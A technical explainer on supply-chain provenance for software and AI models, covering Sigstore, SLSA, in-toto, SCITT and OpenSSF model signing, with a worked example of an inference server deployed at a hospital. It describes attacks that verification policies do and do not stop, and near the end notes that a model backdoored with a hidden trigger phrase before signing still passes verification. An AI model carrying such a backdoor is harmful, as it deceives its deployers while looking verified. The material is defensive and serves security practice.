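Microsoft hired IOActive, a security company, to examine the service before the preview. IOActive's *Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025) covers work from 28 April to 13 June 2025. The consultants reviewed the code of the service and the parts of CCF it uses, and tested a copy that Microsoft set up for them. They also sent it 100,000 messages with randomly altered bits.

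They found one flaw with a security impact, which they rated medium. A copy-and-paste error in CCF put the wrong values into two fields when it processed a hardware attestation report from an AMD processor. Microsoft fixed it, and IOActive confirmed the fix. Three other findings were for information only:

- A script downloaded a development tool without checking its digest or signature. The tool is not part of the production system.
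- CCF's JavaScript engine had a known flaw that could let an attacker run commands, but CCF disables the affected functions.
- The service revealed details of its internal network, which would help only an attacker who was already inside.

IOActive judged the design and code to be robust. It also supported nine security claims, including that the ledger is tamper-evident and that every code upgrade appears in it, to the extent that they depended on the design and code. The review did not cover the hardware, the initial setup or the production deployment. The setup creates the first keys, users and code, and IOActive warned that someone who compromised both the enclave and the service at that point could later make malicious changes that looked legitimate. It recommended making the setup repeatable so that others could verify it.

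Microsoft's overview says the assessment "confirmed the service met its security commitments". This goes further than IOActive's report, which says claims about a particular deployment need to be checked on the production system.

### Other services

Adoption of SCITT is still limited. Developers at an IETF hackathon showed that Microsoft's software and a separate implementation from DataTrails can both issue receipts for the same signed statement. This is encouraging for compatibility, but it was only a demonstration. PublicVCons, a small project, has registered five statements about one artifact on a SCITT service that runs on a local machine and is not yet online.

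People are more active in drafting new uses. In July 2026, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* listed 14 related drafts from individual contributors, more than half of them about AI. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the working group had adopted none of the 14.

No public SCITT service seems to have nearly as wide a range of users as Rekor, which is unsurprising because the standards are only a few months old. Microsoft's service records Microsoft's own releases. The idea of many independent services with different policies, whose receipts users can compare, remains largely untested.

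## How do the four fit together in one release?

A release usually combines SLSA, in-toto and Sigstore. The build platform writes SLSA provenance, puts it into an in-toto Statement, and signs the Statement through Sigstore. SCITT is a separate way to add entries to a log and uses a different envelope.

| | in-toto | SLSA | Sigstore | SCITT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | A format for supply-chain records and a way to check them against a plan | A specification with graded requirements | Signing software and a public service | Standards for logs |
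| Question it answers | Did the right parties carry out the right steps on the right files? | How did someone build this artifact, and how hard would the record be to fake? | Which account or workflow signed this, and when? | Did this issuer register this statement, and under what policy? |
| Data format | Layouts, links and Statements, in JSON | A predicate, usually inside an in-toto Statement | A JSON bundle, with a DSSE envelope if it holds an attestation | COSE envelopes and receipts, in CBOR |
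| Who operates it | Nobody; each project runs the tools | Nobody; build platforms write the records and verifiers assign the levels | The Sigstore project, or a company with its own copy | Whoever runs each transparency service |
| What it leaves to others | The first trusted key, logging, protection against replay | Signing, logging, the safety of the code | The meaning of the claim, and which signer to expect | Issuers' identities, client software, the truth of the statement |

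An in-toto layout lists who may sign for each step. A release with only SLSA provenance and a Sigstore signature has no layout, so its users need another way to learn which signer to expect. Chainguard's *A toolbox for a secure supply chain* suggests TUF, which also distributes Sigstore's keys. Users can also write the expected signer into their own policy, as in the example below.

### An inference server, from build to deployment

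Suppose a company called Acme publishes an inference server, a program that loads a trained AI model and uses it to answer requests. Acme ships the server as a container image, which packages the program with the libraries it needs. The code is in a public GitHub repository, `acme/inference-server`, and GitHub Actions builds the image. The server downloads the model's weights when it starts, so the image's digest does not cover them.

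Artifact attestations are GitHub's feature for signing build records. According to GitHub's *Artifact attestations*, they reach SLSA Build level 2 on their own. For level 3, the build can run in a reusable workflow, which many repositories can call and which GitHub isolates from the calling workflow. Acme keeps a reusable workflow named `build-image.yml` in the repository `acme/shared-workflows`. When Acme tags version 1.4 of the server, `release.yml` in the server's repository calls `build-image.yml`.

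The shared workflow builds an image with the digest `b7e2...` and produces a bundle, simplified here:

```
Sigstore bundle
  certificate         signer: build-image.yml in acme/shared-workflows
                      issuer: GitHub Actions
  timestamp           2026-11-17, 14:02:31
  Rekor entry         position in the log, inclusion proof
  DSSE envelope
    payload type      application/vnd.in-toto+json
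    signature         3045...
    payload           in-toto Statement
      subject         inference-server, sha256 b7e2...
      predicate type  SLSA provenance, version 1
      predicate
        workflow      release.yml in acme/inference-server, tag v1.4
        source        commit 5c0d...
        builder       build-image.yml in acme/shared-workflows
```

According to GitHub's *Introducing Artifact Attestations* (2024), the client signs in the usual Sigstore way and saves the bundle in GitHub's attestation store. For a public repository such as Acme's, it also records the attestation in Rekor. For a private repository, it saves the bundle only in GitHub's store, because GitHub signs with its own copy of Sigstore, which has no transparency log. A company with private code therefore can't search a public log for signatures that someone else made in its name.

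The log entry may contain less than a reader would expect. Cosign's release notes, reproduced in *chore(deps): update dependency sigstore/cosign to v3*, explain that version 3.1.1 sends Rekor v2 a hash of the string that the DSSE signature covers. If Acme's Statement were 1,894 bytes long, the entry would contain:

```
H("DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 1894 " || Statement)
```

This differs from the image's digest, `b7e2...`, so nobody can find the image by searching the log for its digest. The certificate in the entry shows that Acme's workflow signed something at a certain time, but a reader needs the attestation to learn what the workflow signed.

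A hospital now wants to run the server on Kubernetes and accept only images that Acme built properly. GitHub's *Artifact Attestations is generally available* (2024) describes how to set this up. The hospital installs Sigstore's Policy Controller, which checks images before Kubernetes starts them. It adds a TrustRoot, which contains the public keys to rely on, and a ClusterImagePolicy, which contains the rules. It then switches on enforcement for each namespace, a separate area of the cluster. Images in a namespace that the hospital forgets will run unchecked. In plain words, the policy might be:

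```
images:          inference-server, from Acme's registry
signer:          build-image.yml in acme/shared-workflows
issuer:          GitHub Actions
predicate type:  SLSA provenance, version 1
workflow:        release.yml in acme/inference-server, any tag starting with "v"
```

The following table shows how this policy would fare against several attacks.

| What the attacker does | Why the check fails |
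|---|---|
| Replaces the image in the registry | The new image's digest is not the subject of any valid Statement |
| Edits the provenance to name another commit | The DSSE signature no longer matches |
| Builds a malicious image with a workflow in `mallory/server` | The certificate names the wrong signer |
| Calls Acme's shared workflow from `mallory/server` | The provenance names the wrong calling workflow |
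| Points the name `inference-server:1.4` at the old, vulnerable version 1.1 | It passes, because version 1.1 has valid provenance too |
| Adds malicious code to Acme's repository and tags a release | It passes, because every value is as expected |

The fourth attack exploits reusable workflows. The certificate identifies the reusable workflow as the signer, whichever repository called it. If Acme's reusable workflow is public, outsiders can call it too, and a policy that checked only the signer would accept their images.

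The hospital could stop the fifth attack by requiring the exact tag, `v1.4`, and updating the policy with every release. For the sixth it needs evidence about the source code. In-toto's maintainers, in their guest post for SLSA, show how a code review can have its own Statement, whose subject is a Git commit instead of an image. Here the two records would be:

```
code review    subject: commit 5c0d...     result: PASSED
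provenance     subject: image b7e2...      source: commit 5c0d...
```

The shared commit connects the review to the image. A controller that checks only attestations attached to the image would miss the review, because the review's subject is the commit. The policy also has to specify who may sign each type of record, or a compromised build workflow could sign its own code review record.

Acme or a registry could make these comparisons at release time and issue a verification summary for the image. The hospital's controller would then have only one record to check. The summary in the guest post includes digests of the policy and the attestations that the verifier checked. If someone later loosens the policy file, its digest will no longer match the one in the summary.

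### What a SCITT service would add

Suppose several hospitals buy software together and use a shared SCITT service. Its registration policy accepts provenance only from approved vendors and test reports only from two named security auditors. After Acme's release, the log might contain these entries:

```
40  provenance for b7e2...           issuer: Acme
41  security test of b7e2...         issuer: auditor
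42  support ends on 30 June 2028     issuer: Acme
```

All three use the same subject, so a hospital can find them together. Birkholz and colleagues list in-toto and SLSA among the formats that a statement's payload may use. Their design also lets the service inspect payloads of types it understands, so the hospitals' service could reject provenance that names an unexpected build platform.

An auditor could also make a signed statement without SCITT, by putting the test result in an in-toto Statement, signing it through Sigstore and recording it in Rekor. But Rekor would accept the same statement from anyone with a valid signature, so each hospital would have to know which auditors to trust. With SCITT, the hospitals can decide this once and record that rule in the log.

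The service also gives the hospitals a second log. An attacker who wants to hide a false attestation must then defeat both operators, but only if the hospitals require proof from both. If they accept proof from either log, the second log makes them less safe, because the attacker can choose the weaker one.

SCITT would mostly be redundant for an open-source release whose users only want to know where a build came from. The provenance is already public in form, Rekor provides an inclusion proof, and a second log that nobody reads would add little. SCITT is more useful when Acme's repository is private, since GitHub then provides no log, though a private copy of Rekor could provide one too. It is most useful to groups whose members already identify each other in some other way and want common rules about who may make which claims.

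### Where DSSE and COSE do not fit

The hospitals cannot simply upload Acme's bundle to their SCITT service. SCITT requires every signed statement to be a COSE envelope, while Sigstore's bundle contains a DSSE one. Both formats protect the payload's type along with its content, but their signatures cover different bytes:

```
DSSE:  DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 1894 <Statement>
COSE:  [ "Signature1", <protected header>, <external data>, <Statement> ]
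```

Converting one envelope into the other therefore invalidates the signature, and someone with a private key has to sign again. This limitation comes from the envelopes and the tools rather than from in-toto's records, which an enhancement proposal called ITE-5 separated from any particular envelope.

Logging COSE signatures in Rekor has also become harder. Rekor v1 has an entry type for COSE envelopes, but Sigstore removed it from v2, along with eight others, because few people used them. Clients can use the old type only while v1 still accepts entries. In principle, a client could log a COSE signature in v2 the way Cosign now logs attestations, by submitting a hash of the bytes that the signature covers. Verifiers would then need software that can reconstruct those bytes.

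There are three ways to get Acme's evidence into a SCITT log.

Acme wraps the entire Sigstore bundle as the payload of a COSE envelope and signs the envelope with a key the service recognises. The bundle stays intact, so a user can still extract it and verify the original signature. But the service has to check only the outer signature. If its policy does not require checking the bundle too, Acme could register a bundle with a broken signature or the wrong signer and still get a receipt. A careful user therefore has to verify both layers, with two sets of tools and two sets of trusted keys.

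**Registering a digest.** Acme signs a COSE envelope with only the bundle's digest as its payload. RFC 9995, *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Hash Envelope* (Steele, Lasker and Birkholz), defines the three header fields for this, which SCITT's SBOM example also uses. The standard forbids the usual COSE field for the payload's type because readers might not know whether it described the digest or the original file. It also recommends a signature algorithm at least as strong as the hash.

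The service can't inspect the bundle, and the user has to get exactly the same bytes from somewhere else. If a registry stores the bundle in another JSON layout, the digest won't match, even though the signature inside may still be valid.

The build workflow signs the Statement twice, in a DSSE envelope for Sigstore and in a COSE envelope for SCITT. Users of either system can verify their copy with ordinary tools. RFC 9943 tells issuers not to use one key for several purposes, so the workflow should request a separate Fulcio certificate for the COSE signature. The SCITT service would have to accept Fulcio's root certificate as a trust anchor and register the statement before the certificate expires. The workflow also has to ensure that both envelopes contain the same Statement, because neither system checks this.

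Wrapping seems best for build provenance, which is usually small and worth keeping with its original signature. A digest suits a large or confidential SBOM. Signing twice makes sense mainly when some users have only COSE tools.

There seems to be no maintained bridge that does any of this automatically, so an organisation that wants both systems has to write and maintain the connecting code itself. Microsoft's service avoids the problem because Microsoft controls both ends, and its signing system produces COSE envelopes from the start.

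### What registries and GitHub generate and store

Acme's server also depends on other people's packages, and the evidence for those varies with where Acme got them.

| | What it provides | Who signs | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | SLSA provenance and a publish attestation for each version published with provenance | The publisher's workflow signs the provenance; npm signs the publish attestation | npm's attestation API |
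| PyPI | Usually a publish attestation for each file; SLSA provenance is optional | The publisher's workflow | PyPI's integrity API |
| GitHub | SLSA provenance, and an SBOM attestation if the project wants one | The project's workflow | GitHub's attestation store |
| Container registries | Storage for whatever a publisher attaches | The publisher or a third party | Alongside the image |

**npm** is the main registry for JavaScript packages. Sigstore will sign provenance for anyone, so a workflow in `mallory/parser` could produce a genuine signature on a package that claims to be `parser` 2.1. The second bundle contains a publish attestation, which the registry creates when an authorised user publishes a package, according to npm's *Generating provenance statements*. Mallory cannot obtain one for `parser` without permission to publish that package.

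The npm client writes the provenance during the build, where another build step could falsify it by changing environment variables. npm therefore does not take the provenance at its word. According to *Details on npm provenance*, a technical note on the system, npm makes several checks before accepting a version:

- The Sigstore signature is valid, and the certificate comes from a supported build platform.
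- The build ran on a cloud-hosted machine and from a public repository.
- The provenance agrees with the certificate, which the build cannot falsify.
- The package's name, version and SHA-512 digest match the Statement's subject.
- The repository that the package lists as its source matches the one in the certificate.

Since July 2025, npm has generated provenance by default for packages that use trusted publishing from GitHub or GitLab. Nesbitt notes that npm added the build platform CircleCI as a trusted publisher in April 2026, but without provenance. A package from a trusted publisher can therefore lack a build record.

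**PyPI**, Python's package registry, also uses the in-toto format, but it requires the predicate of its publish attestation to be empty or absent. The useful information is in the subject, which identifies the file, and in the certificate, which identifies the workflow that published it. Nesbitt found that the evidence for one file of pip 26.2.2, Python's package installer, consisted of a single attestation of this kind.

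The publish attestation is not SLSA build provenance. A developer could compile a package on a laptop and have the release workflow upload the finished file. The attestation would be valid, and the certificate would name a real repository and commit, but the file might not have come from that commit. If Acme's policy required SLSA provenance for every dependency, Acme would reject this copy of pip.

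PyPI also accepts SLSA provenance but warns that the provenance may have little connection to the workflow that published the file, since projects often build in one workflow and publish from another. PyPI leaves users to decide which builders to accept.

PyPI also stores attestations in its own format, which contains the same material as a Sigstore bundle in a different structure. PyPI's *Producing attestations* describes how to convert bundles to this format. Publishers may add attestations after uploading a file, so a company that collects them has to check for new ones.

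GitHub's artifact attestations work for any file a workflow produces, including one that never goes to a package registry. GitHub advises projects to sign releases that people will download and run, but not frequent test builds or individual source files.

GitHub's *Strengthen your supply chain with code-to-cloud traceability and SLSA Build Level 3* (2026) describes records that a company can make after the build, reporting where an image is stored, where it is running, and whether that running copy is exposed to the internet. If commit `5c0d...` turned out to contain a backdoor, Acme could use provenance to find the affected images and these records to find the copies running in its own systems. Acme would not see the hospital's copy unless the hospital reported it.

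A container registry usually stores attestations as separate objects beside the image. Older versions of Cosign find them by tag name. For an image with digest `b7e2...`, the signature's tag is `sha256-b7e2....sig`, and attestation tags end in `.att`. Version 1.1 of the Open Container Initiative's image and registry standards introduced a newer method. Each attestation contains a field that points to the image, and a client can query the registry for everything that points to `b7e2...`.

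Cosign version 3 uses the newer method by default, but some other tools do not. Tekton is a build system that runs on Kubernetes, and its *OCI Storage Encoding Format* documentation still lists the older tags as the default and Sigstore bundles as an option. A verifier that looks in only one place may wrongly report that an image has no attestations. The same can happen if someone copies an image to another registry without its attached objects.

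Anyone who can write to the registry can attach an attestation, so a verifier has to check the signature and the signer before relying on it. An attacker with that access could also delete the genuine attestations, and the hospital's policy would then block the image from starting.

One tool can verify much of this evidence once the user has found it. Sigstore's *cosign Verification of npm Provenance, GitHub Artifact Attestations, and Homebrew Provenance* shows that Cosign can check all three in the same way: the user downloads the artifact, fetches its bundle, and supplies the expected signer. With npm, the user first has to separate the provenance from the publish attestation, because npm returns both together. Different systems keep their attestations in different places. In September 2026 the in-toto project accepted a catalogue of these locations, compiled by Sivana Hamer of North Carolina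 State University. According to Nesbitt, it covers package registries, Git repositories, container registries, GitHub's API, Rekor and a dedicated storage service called Archivista.

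## How is an AI model signed and checked?

The evidence for Acme's container image does not cover the model's weights, which need their own signature. The main format for that signature is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which Google, NVIDIA and the AI security company HiddenLayer helped develop. OMS reuses the in-toto Statement, the DSSE envelope and the Sigstore bundle, and adds a way to cover a whole directory with one signature.

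### Why models need their own format

Developers usually share models through websites called hubs, such as Hugging Face and Kaggle. The team that deploys a model is often not the team that trained it. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) points out that nothing on a hub shows whether an uploaded model is the one its creators intended to release.

Besides weights and configuration files, a model's directory usually contains a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model works with. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), Hugging Face recommended weight files of about 20 GB and allowed no file above 50 GB.

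If a publisher signs the directory as a single archive, a user who needs only some of the files has to download and hash all of them, and a small configuration change means signing and distributing the whole archive again. If the publisher signs each file separately, an attacker can combine this year's weights with last year's configuration, and every signature will still be valid.

OMS instead signs a manifest, a list of all the files with a digest for each. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), adds that a manifest lets users check only the files they need. This helps when a hub offers the same weights in several formats. The signature goes in a separate file because putting it inside the model would require changing every model format.

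### Signing a model

Suppose Acme signs a model called `acme-chat` with the `model_signing` program:

```
model_signing sign acme-chat
```

The program goes through these steps:

1. It lists the files in the directory. It skips files that belong to the version control system Git, such as `.gitattributes`, and any others that Acme excludes. If it finds a symbolic link, which points to a file elsewhere, it stops with an error unless Acme has allowed links.
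2. It computes a digest of each file, using SHA-256 by default. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the documentation for this step, describes an option to divide large files into 1 GB pieces and hash them in parallel.
3. It puts the file paths and digests into an in-toto Statement.
4. It signs the Statement and puts both into a DSSE envelope.
5. It saves the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, along with the certificate or other material that a verifier needs. The default file name is `model.sig`.

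The manifest for `acme-chat` might contain:

```
config.json                         3a90...
model-00001-of-00002.safetensors    c41f...
model-00002-of-00002.safetensors    07de...
tokenizer.json                      b852...
```

The program finishes hashing the model before it starts signing, so hashing even a very large model does not use up the ten minutes for which a Sigstore certificate is valid.

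### Checking the signature

A user who downloads the model supplies the signature file and the identity and issuer they expect. The program checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

| Change since signing | Result |
|---|---|
| Someone altered a listed file | Verification fails |
| A listed file is missing | Verification fails |
| Someone added a file | Verification fails, unless the user has chosen to ignore unsigned files |
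| Someone altered a file that the signer excluded | Verification passes |

Red Hat demonstrated the second case with one of IBM's Granite models. After Red Hat deleted `config.json`, the program reported a signature mismatch.

Version 1.1 added the option to ignore unsigned files, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. The option is convenient when a directory has collected logs or other harmless files. However, an attacker could add a Python script or a second set of weights, and the software that loads the model might use the added file instead of a signed one.

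Since version 1.1, the signature also records which files the signer excluded, and the program can skip those files automatically. If Acme excludes a file that affects how the model behaves, an attacker can change that file without the signature check detecting it.

The strict treatment of added files means that the signature no longer matches the directory if Acme stores another attestation, such as an SBOM or a test result, beside the model after signing it. *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures* (Bean, 2025) proposed skipping such files by default. In April 2026 the project put the change on hold until it had a general rule for exclusions.

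An early version of the program also reported that verification had passed, and returned the success code, even when verification had failed. A deployment script that relied on this code would have accepted an altered model. Sigstore fixed the bug in version 1.0.1.

### Which keys leave a public record

OMS works with several kinds of key, and only one of them puts the signature in a public log.

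| Signing method | What the verifier needs | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Public Sigstore service | The expected identity and issuer | Rekor, which is public |
| Private Sigstore service | The same, plus the company's own root keys | The company's log, if it runs one |
| Private key | The matching public key | None |
| Certificate, self-signed or from an authority | A certificate the verifier already trusts | None |
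| Key held in a hardware device (PKCS #11) | The public key or certificate | None |

All five methods produce a file in Sigstore's bundle format, so a "Sigstore bundle" doesn't necessarily have an entry in Sigstore's log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends the project's public service as the default, partly because the log would expose an insider who signed a model in the company's name. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) leaves signers to watch the log for such signatures.

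### Who signs models

The OpenSSF working group released version 1.0 of the software on 4 April 2025. That June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) announced the format as a separate standard so that other programs could implement it.

NVIDIA started even earlier and, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. It uses its own certificate instead of Sigstore's public service, so outsiders can't search Rekor for signatures in NVIDIA's name. Users who follow its instructions download the certificate from NGC, which also supplies the models. An attacker who controlled NGC could replace the model, signature and certificate together, so a careful user would obtain the certificate separately and keep it.

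NVIDIA signs a model just before publishing it. One of its examples is a 131 GB copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature shows that NVIDIA released that copy, but not that it matches what Meta produced. CoSAI recommends signing at the end of training as well, since an insider could alter the model before publication.

Adoption elsewhere is patchier:

- IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore, but calls this experimental.
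- Kaggle, which Google owns, tested automatic signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signs each model during upload under the uploader's Kaggle identity. This requires no extra work from the uploader, but it shows only which account uploaded the model.
- Hugging Face does not seem to have built OMS signing or checking into its site. Publishers can still upload a signature file with their model, and users can check it themselves.

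Users also have to do most of the checking themselves. NVIDIA's software for running models, NIM, automatically compares downloaded files with checksums, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes checking the signature as a separate procedure for the user. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) found that, as of July 2026, publishers had begun to sign models but checks at download were still manual.

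### The Coalition for Secure AI's three levels

CoSAI proposes that organisations adopt model signing in three stages, which it calls maturity levels:

1. **Basic artifact integrity.** Acme signs the model's files, and users can detect changes.
2. **Signature chaining and lineage.** Acme also links its signature to those of the model and other artifacts it started from.
3. **Structured attestations and policy.** Acme signs detailed claims about how it made the model and how the model performed in tests. A customer's software can then automatically reject a model that, for example, lacks a required test result.

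OMS signatures currently provide the first level. The format can hold further claims, and its developers plan to add them. CoSAI expects partners to be at different levels for some time, so a company at level 3 will still need a policy for models with only a basic signature.

CoSAI overstates some benefits of signing. It says that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence", but a valid signature on a carelessly trained model would help show who released it. It also says that signing all of a producer's models prevents others from releasing a model under the producer's name, but someone could still upload an unsigned one, and users who don't check signatures would not notice.

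### How long does hashing take?

Signing a short manifest is quick, but hashing the files takes time in proportion to their size. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB.

Kliukovkin timed SHA-256 on a rented server with eight virtual processors, using test files of the same size as real models:

| | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download only | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
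| Hash during the download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hash after the download | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing the 14 GB model after the download added 13.3 seconds, a rate of about 1.05 GB per second. At this rate, the larger model should need:

```
140 GB / 1.05 GB per second = 133 seconds
```

It actually needed 1,186 seconds, or nearly 20 minutes. The server had 32 GB of memory, so it could keep the smaller model in memory after downloading it but had to read the larger one back from disk. The disk could deliver about 0.131 GB per second:

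```
140 GB / 0.131 GB per second = 1,069 seconds
```

The slow disk therefore causes most of the delay. If a server's disk could deliver 10 GB per second, ten processor cores hashing separate 1 GB pieces could finish in about 14 seconds.

Hashing during the download added almost no time, because the processor could hash each part of the file while waiting for the next. Kliukovkin did not measure how long it takes to check a signature, but that time does not depend on the model's size.

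### Sentry: checking on the GPU

A check at download does not detect later changes to the files on disk. Ideally, a server would check the weights every time it loads them. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) does this on the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. Some systems move weights from storage straight to the GPU, so the main processor cannot hash them as they load.

Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes. Thousands of GPU threads hash the blocks in parallel and then combine the digests in a Merkle tree. The fastest version reads each layer in place in GPU memory. For GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, it needed 54 MB of extra memory, while a version that first copied all the layers together needed 8.6 GB.

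Gan and Ghodsi tested five models on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU and compared the results with ordinary hashing on a 64-core processor. Their headline 269-fold speedup is for GPT2-XL with the hash function SHA-3. The speedup was smaller with SHA-256, which OMS uses by default, because modern processors have special instructions for it. It ranged from 1.1 to 30 times on the A6000 and reached 52 times on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

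Sentry also checks datasets. Training software usually shuffles the data, which would change an ordinary digest, so Sentry uses a lattice hash. It hashes each item separately and adds up the results:

```
total = h(item 1) + h(item 2) + ... + h(item n)
```

It discards any overflow, so the total keeps a fixed length. The order of the items doesn't affect the total. If the data comes from several providers, Sentry keeps a separate total for each and compares it with the total that provider signed.

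With small batches of 32 items, these checks took up 13% of the data-processing time for an image dataset, compared with 41% on the main processor. For a text dataset, the share fell from 76% to 5%. However, Sentry can compare a total only after it has processed the whole dataset, so a program that trains on each batch as it arrives would detect an altered image only after training on it.

Sentry works only with NVIDIA GPUs, and the largest model tested was very small by 2026 standards. Sentry's digests also differ from those in an OMS manifest, which cover files on disk, so a publisher would have to sign both.

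### Where can a server check a model?

On Kubernetes, an admission controller like the hospital's can check a model only if the model arrives in the same way as an image. Kliukovkin compared four ways to deliver a model in KServe, a platform for running models on Kubernetes, and timed three of them with a 140 GB model:

| Delivery method | Can an admission controller check it? | First start | Later start on the same machine |
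|---|---|---|---|
| Model packaged as an image and mounted directly | Yes | 76 minutes | 11.7 seconds |
| Model packaged as an image and run as a helper container | Yes | 77 minutes | 15.8 seconds |
| Image that KServe's own downloader fetches | No | Not measured | Not measured |
| Files downloaded from cloud storage | No | 39 minutes | 41 minutes |

The first two methods let an admission controller approve an exact digest, and Kubernetes then fetches the image with that digest. Current controllers need extra configuration to do this for directly mounted models. The first start is slow because Kubernetes writes the model to disk twice, but the machine then keeps a copy for later starts.

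With the other two methods, KServe's downloader fetches the model after the admission controller has made its decision. Someone could replace the files in between, so only the downloader can reliably check what arrives. Kliukovkin has proposed that it compare the files with an expected digest or check their OMS signature. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal in July 2026. (Kliukovkin also wrote the code for the first and third methods, and has published the test data so that others can repeat the measurements.)

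Under this proposal, a model without a signature would not start, because otherwise an attacker who controlled the storage could delete the signature to avoid the check. A milder mode would start the model and issue a warning, but Kliukovkin intends it only for a transition period and says it offers no protection.

A signature check alone would accept an old model with a known flaw, or a different model from the same publisher. The proposal therefore lets the operator specify the model's name and, where available, its version. The proposal does not protect against another container with write access to the same storage changing the files after the check.

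*Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an early version of Sigstore's own tool for Kubernetes. The tool adds a small program that checks the model's OMS signature before the main program starts. If the check fails, the main program doesn't run. The tool checks only workloads that have a particular label when Kubernetes creates them, so a workload without the label runs unchecked.

### What a valid signature does not show

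A valid signature on `acme-chat` does not rule out a backdoor, such as a hidden response to a certain phrase. If an attacker planted one before Acme signed the model, the manifest contains the digests of the backdoored weights, so verification succeeds.

The signature also does not show that the model is safe to load. Google (2025) warns that attackers can hide code in some model file formats. One such format is pickle, a Python format that can run commands as soon as a program opens the file. CoSAI therefore suggests that a company could adopt a policy of rejecting all pickle files. The software that loads the model is usually a separate package outside the signed directory, so it needs its own checks.

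Someone who uses a model through a website or an API never receives the files, so they cannot hash them. Sharif points out in a draft submitted to the IETF that Sigstore's signatures on model files do not cover the answers a model gives. A provider could publish one signed model and answer requests with another.

A basic OMS signature also doesn't identify the training data. Maruseac and colleagues plan to let publishers include the data sources and the hardware they used. Those entries would be Acme's own claims, and Acme could leave out a dataset without invalidating the signature.

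## Can provenance reach the training data, the training run and modified copies?

A signature on `acme-chat` covers only the finished files. To trace the model further back, a verifier needs a record of the training run and its inputs. In 2023 Google proposed treating training as a build and training data as a dependency, so that SLSA's rules could apply without extensions for machine learning.

### Training as a build

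Suppose Acme made `acme-chat` by fine-tuning an open model on its own data. A simplified SLSA provenance record for the run might contain:

```
subject                 acme-chat          sha256 6e2b...
buildType               <fine-tuning run, version 1>
externalParameters      training code      acme/train, tag v3
                        settings file      chat.yaml
resolvedDependencies    training code      commit 91ce...
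                        base model         sha256 5d07...
                        dataset            sha256 a418...
                        container image    sha256 f3d8...
builder.id              <Acme's training cluster>
metadata                started 2 November, finished 9 November
```

The settings file contains the hyperparameters, which are choices that control training, such as how far each batch of examples may shift the weights. The file is in the repository, so the commit fixes its contents. If someone later finds a flaw in the base model or the training software, Acme can search its records for the affected models and retrain only those.

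In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a longer list that includes how the run sampled the data, the random seeds, the type of processor and a checksum of the training log. They would put these claims into in-toto predicates and sign them through Sigstore. They would record the hyperparameters only as hashes, so Acme could later prove which settings it used without publishing them now. But a verifier with only the hashes could not judge whether the settings were sensible.

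A gate would then check the claims before a model enters a company's systems, and allow, quarantine or block the model. For example, it would quarantine a model that has no signer's identity and uses a file format that can run code. The publisher could supply the missing evidence or repackage the model. Tan and colleagues have not yet measured how well the gate works.

### Where the comparison strains

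An ordinary build runs one script on a hosted platform, often for a few minutes. Google's 2024 white paper *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* explains that training is often a series of improvised steps on several systems. Because a training run is long and expensive, many training libraries also let people add new data or code during it. A platform at Build level 3 would have to prevent these changes or record each one as an external parameter.

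If Acme's engineers have administrator access to the training cluster, they can alter the provenance, so the run falls short of Build level 3. In 2023, Google proposed using existing platforms such as GitHub Actions for models that train without specialised chips, but nearly all large models need them. The white paper calls for reusable training services that support such chips.

Long training runs periodically save the weights as a checkpoint, so that training can resume after a failure. An attacker could alter a checkpoint and then interrupt the run, so that training resumes from the altered weights while the final record still lists the correct code and data. Signing each checkpoint would expose the change, but Google's signing library left checkpoint signing off by default because checkpoints can be huge.

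The white paper describes three ways to record what a run reads, each with a drawback:

| Method | Drawback |
|---|---|
| The training libraries log every dataset and model they open | They miss data that enters by another route |
| The company searches its storage system's logs | It is hard to tell which file accesses belong to which model |
| A sandbox blocks every file that is not on a declared list | Every team has to run its jobs in the sandbox |

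Datasets are also harder to identify than source code. People clean, copy and extend them without giving them a new version number, and a source such as search logs changes all the time. Acme can hash a fixed copy, but a single digest for the whole dataset can't show whether a particular document was in it.

A Merkle tree with one entry per training document could provide an inclusion proof that a given document is in the recorded dataset. For a billion documents, the entries' digests alone would take up 32 GB. Proving that a document was absent would require something more, such as sorting the entries so that two adjacent entries show that nothing lies between them. Both proofs work only for exact copies of a document.

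Acme may also want to keep its data private. It can publish the digest, which reveals nothing about the contents, and show the data only to an auditor, who can confirm that the two match. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow" without credible claims about the data, and notes that widely used text collections often have missing or ambiguous licence information. It also cites research on certifying a private dataset's statistical properties without revealing the examples.

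Training seldom produces the same weights twice, so an outsider who repeated Acme's run and got different weights could neither confirm nor refute Acme's account.

### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials extends the SBOM, the list of a program's components, to models and datasets. Two established formats are CycloneDX's ML-BOM and the AI profile of SPDX. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, published a voluntary list of what such a document should contain. It includes:

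| Subject | Examples of what to list |
|---|---|
| Model | Producer, version, digest, licence, training methods, the model it derives from |
| Dataset | Digest, licence, origin, collection method, cleaning and labelling steps, any personal or copyrighted data |
| Whole system | Components, how data flows between them, intended use |
| Security | Protective measures, certifications, where to find known vulnerabilities |

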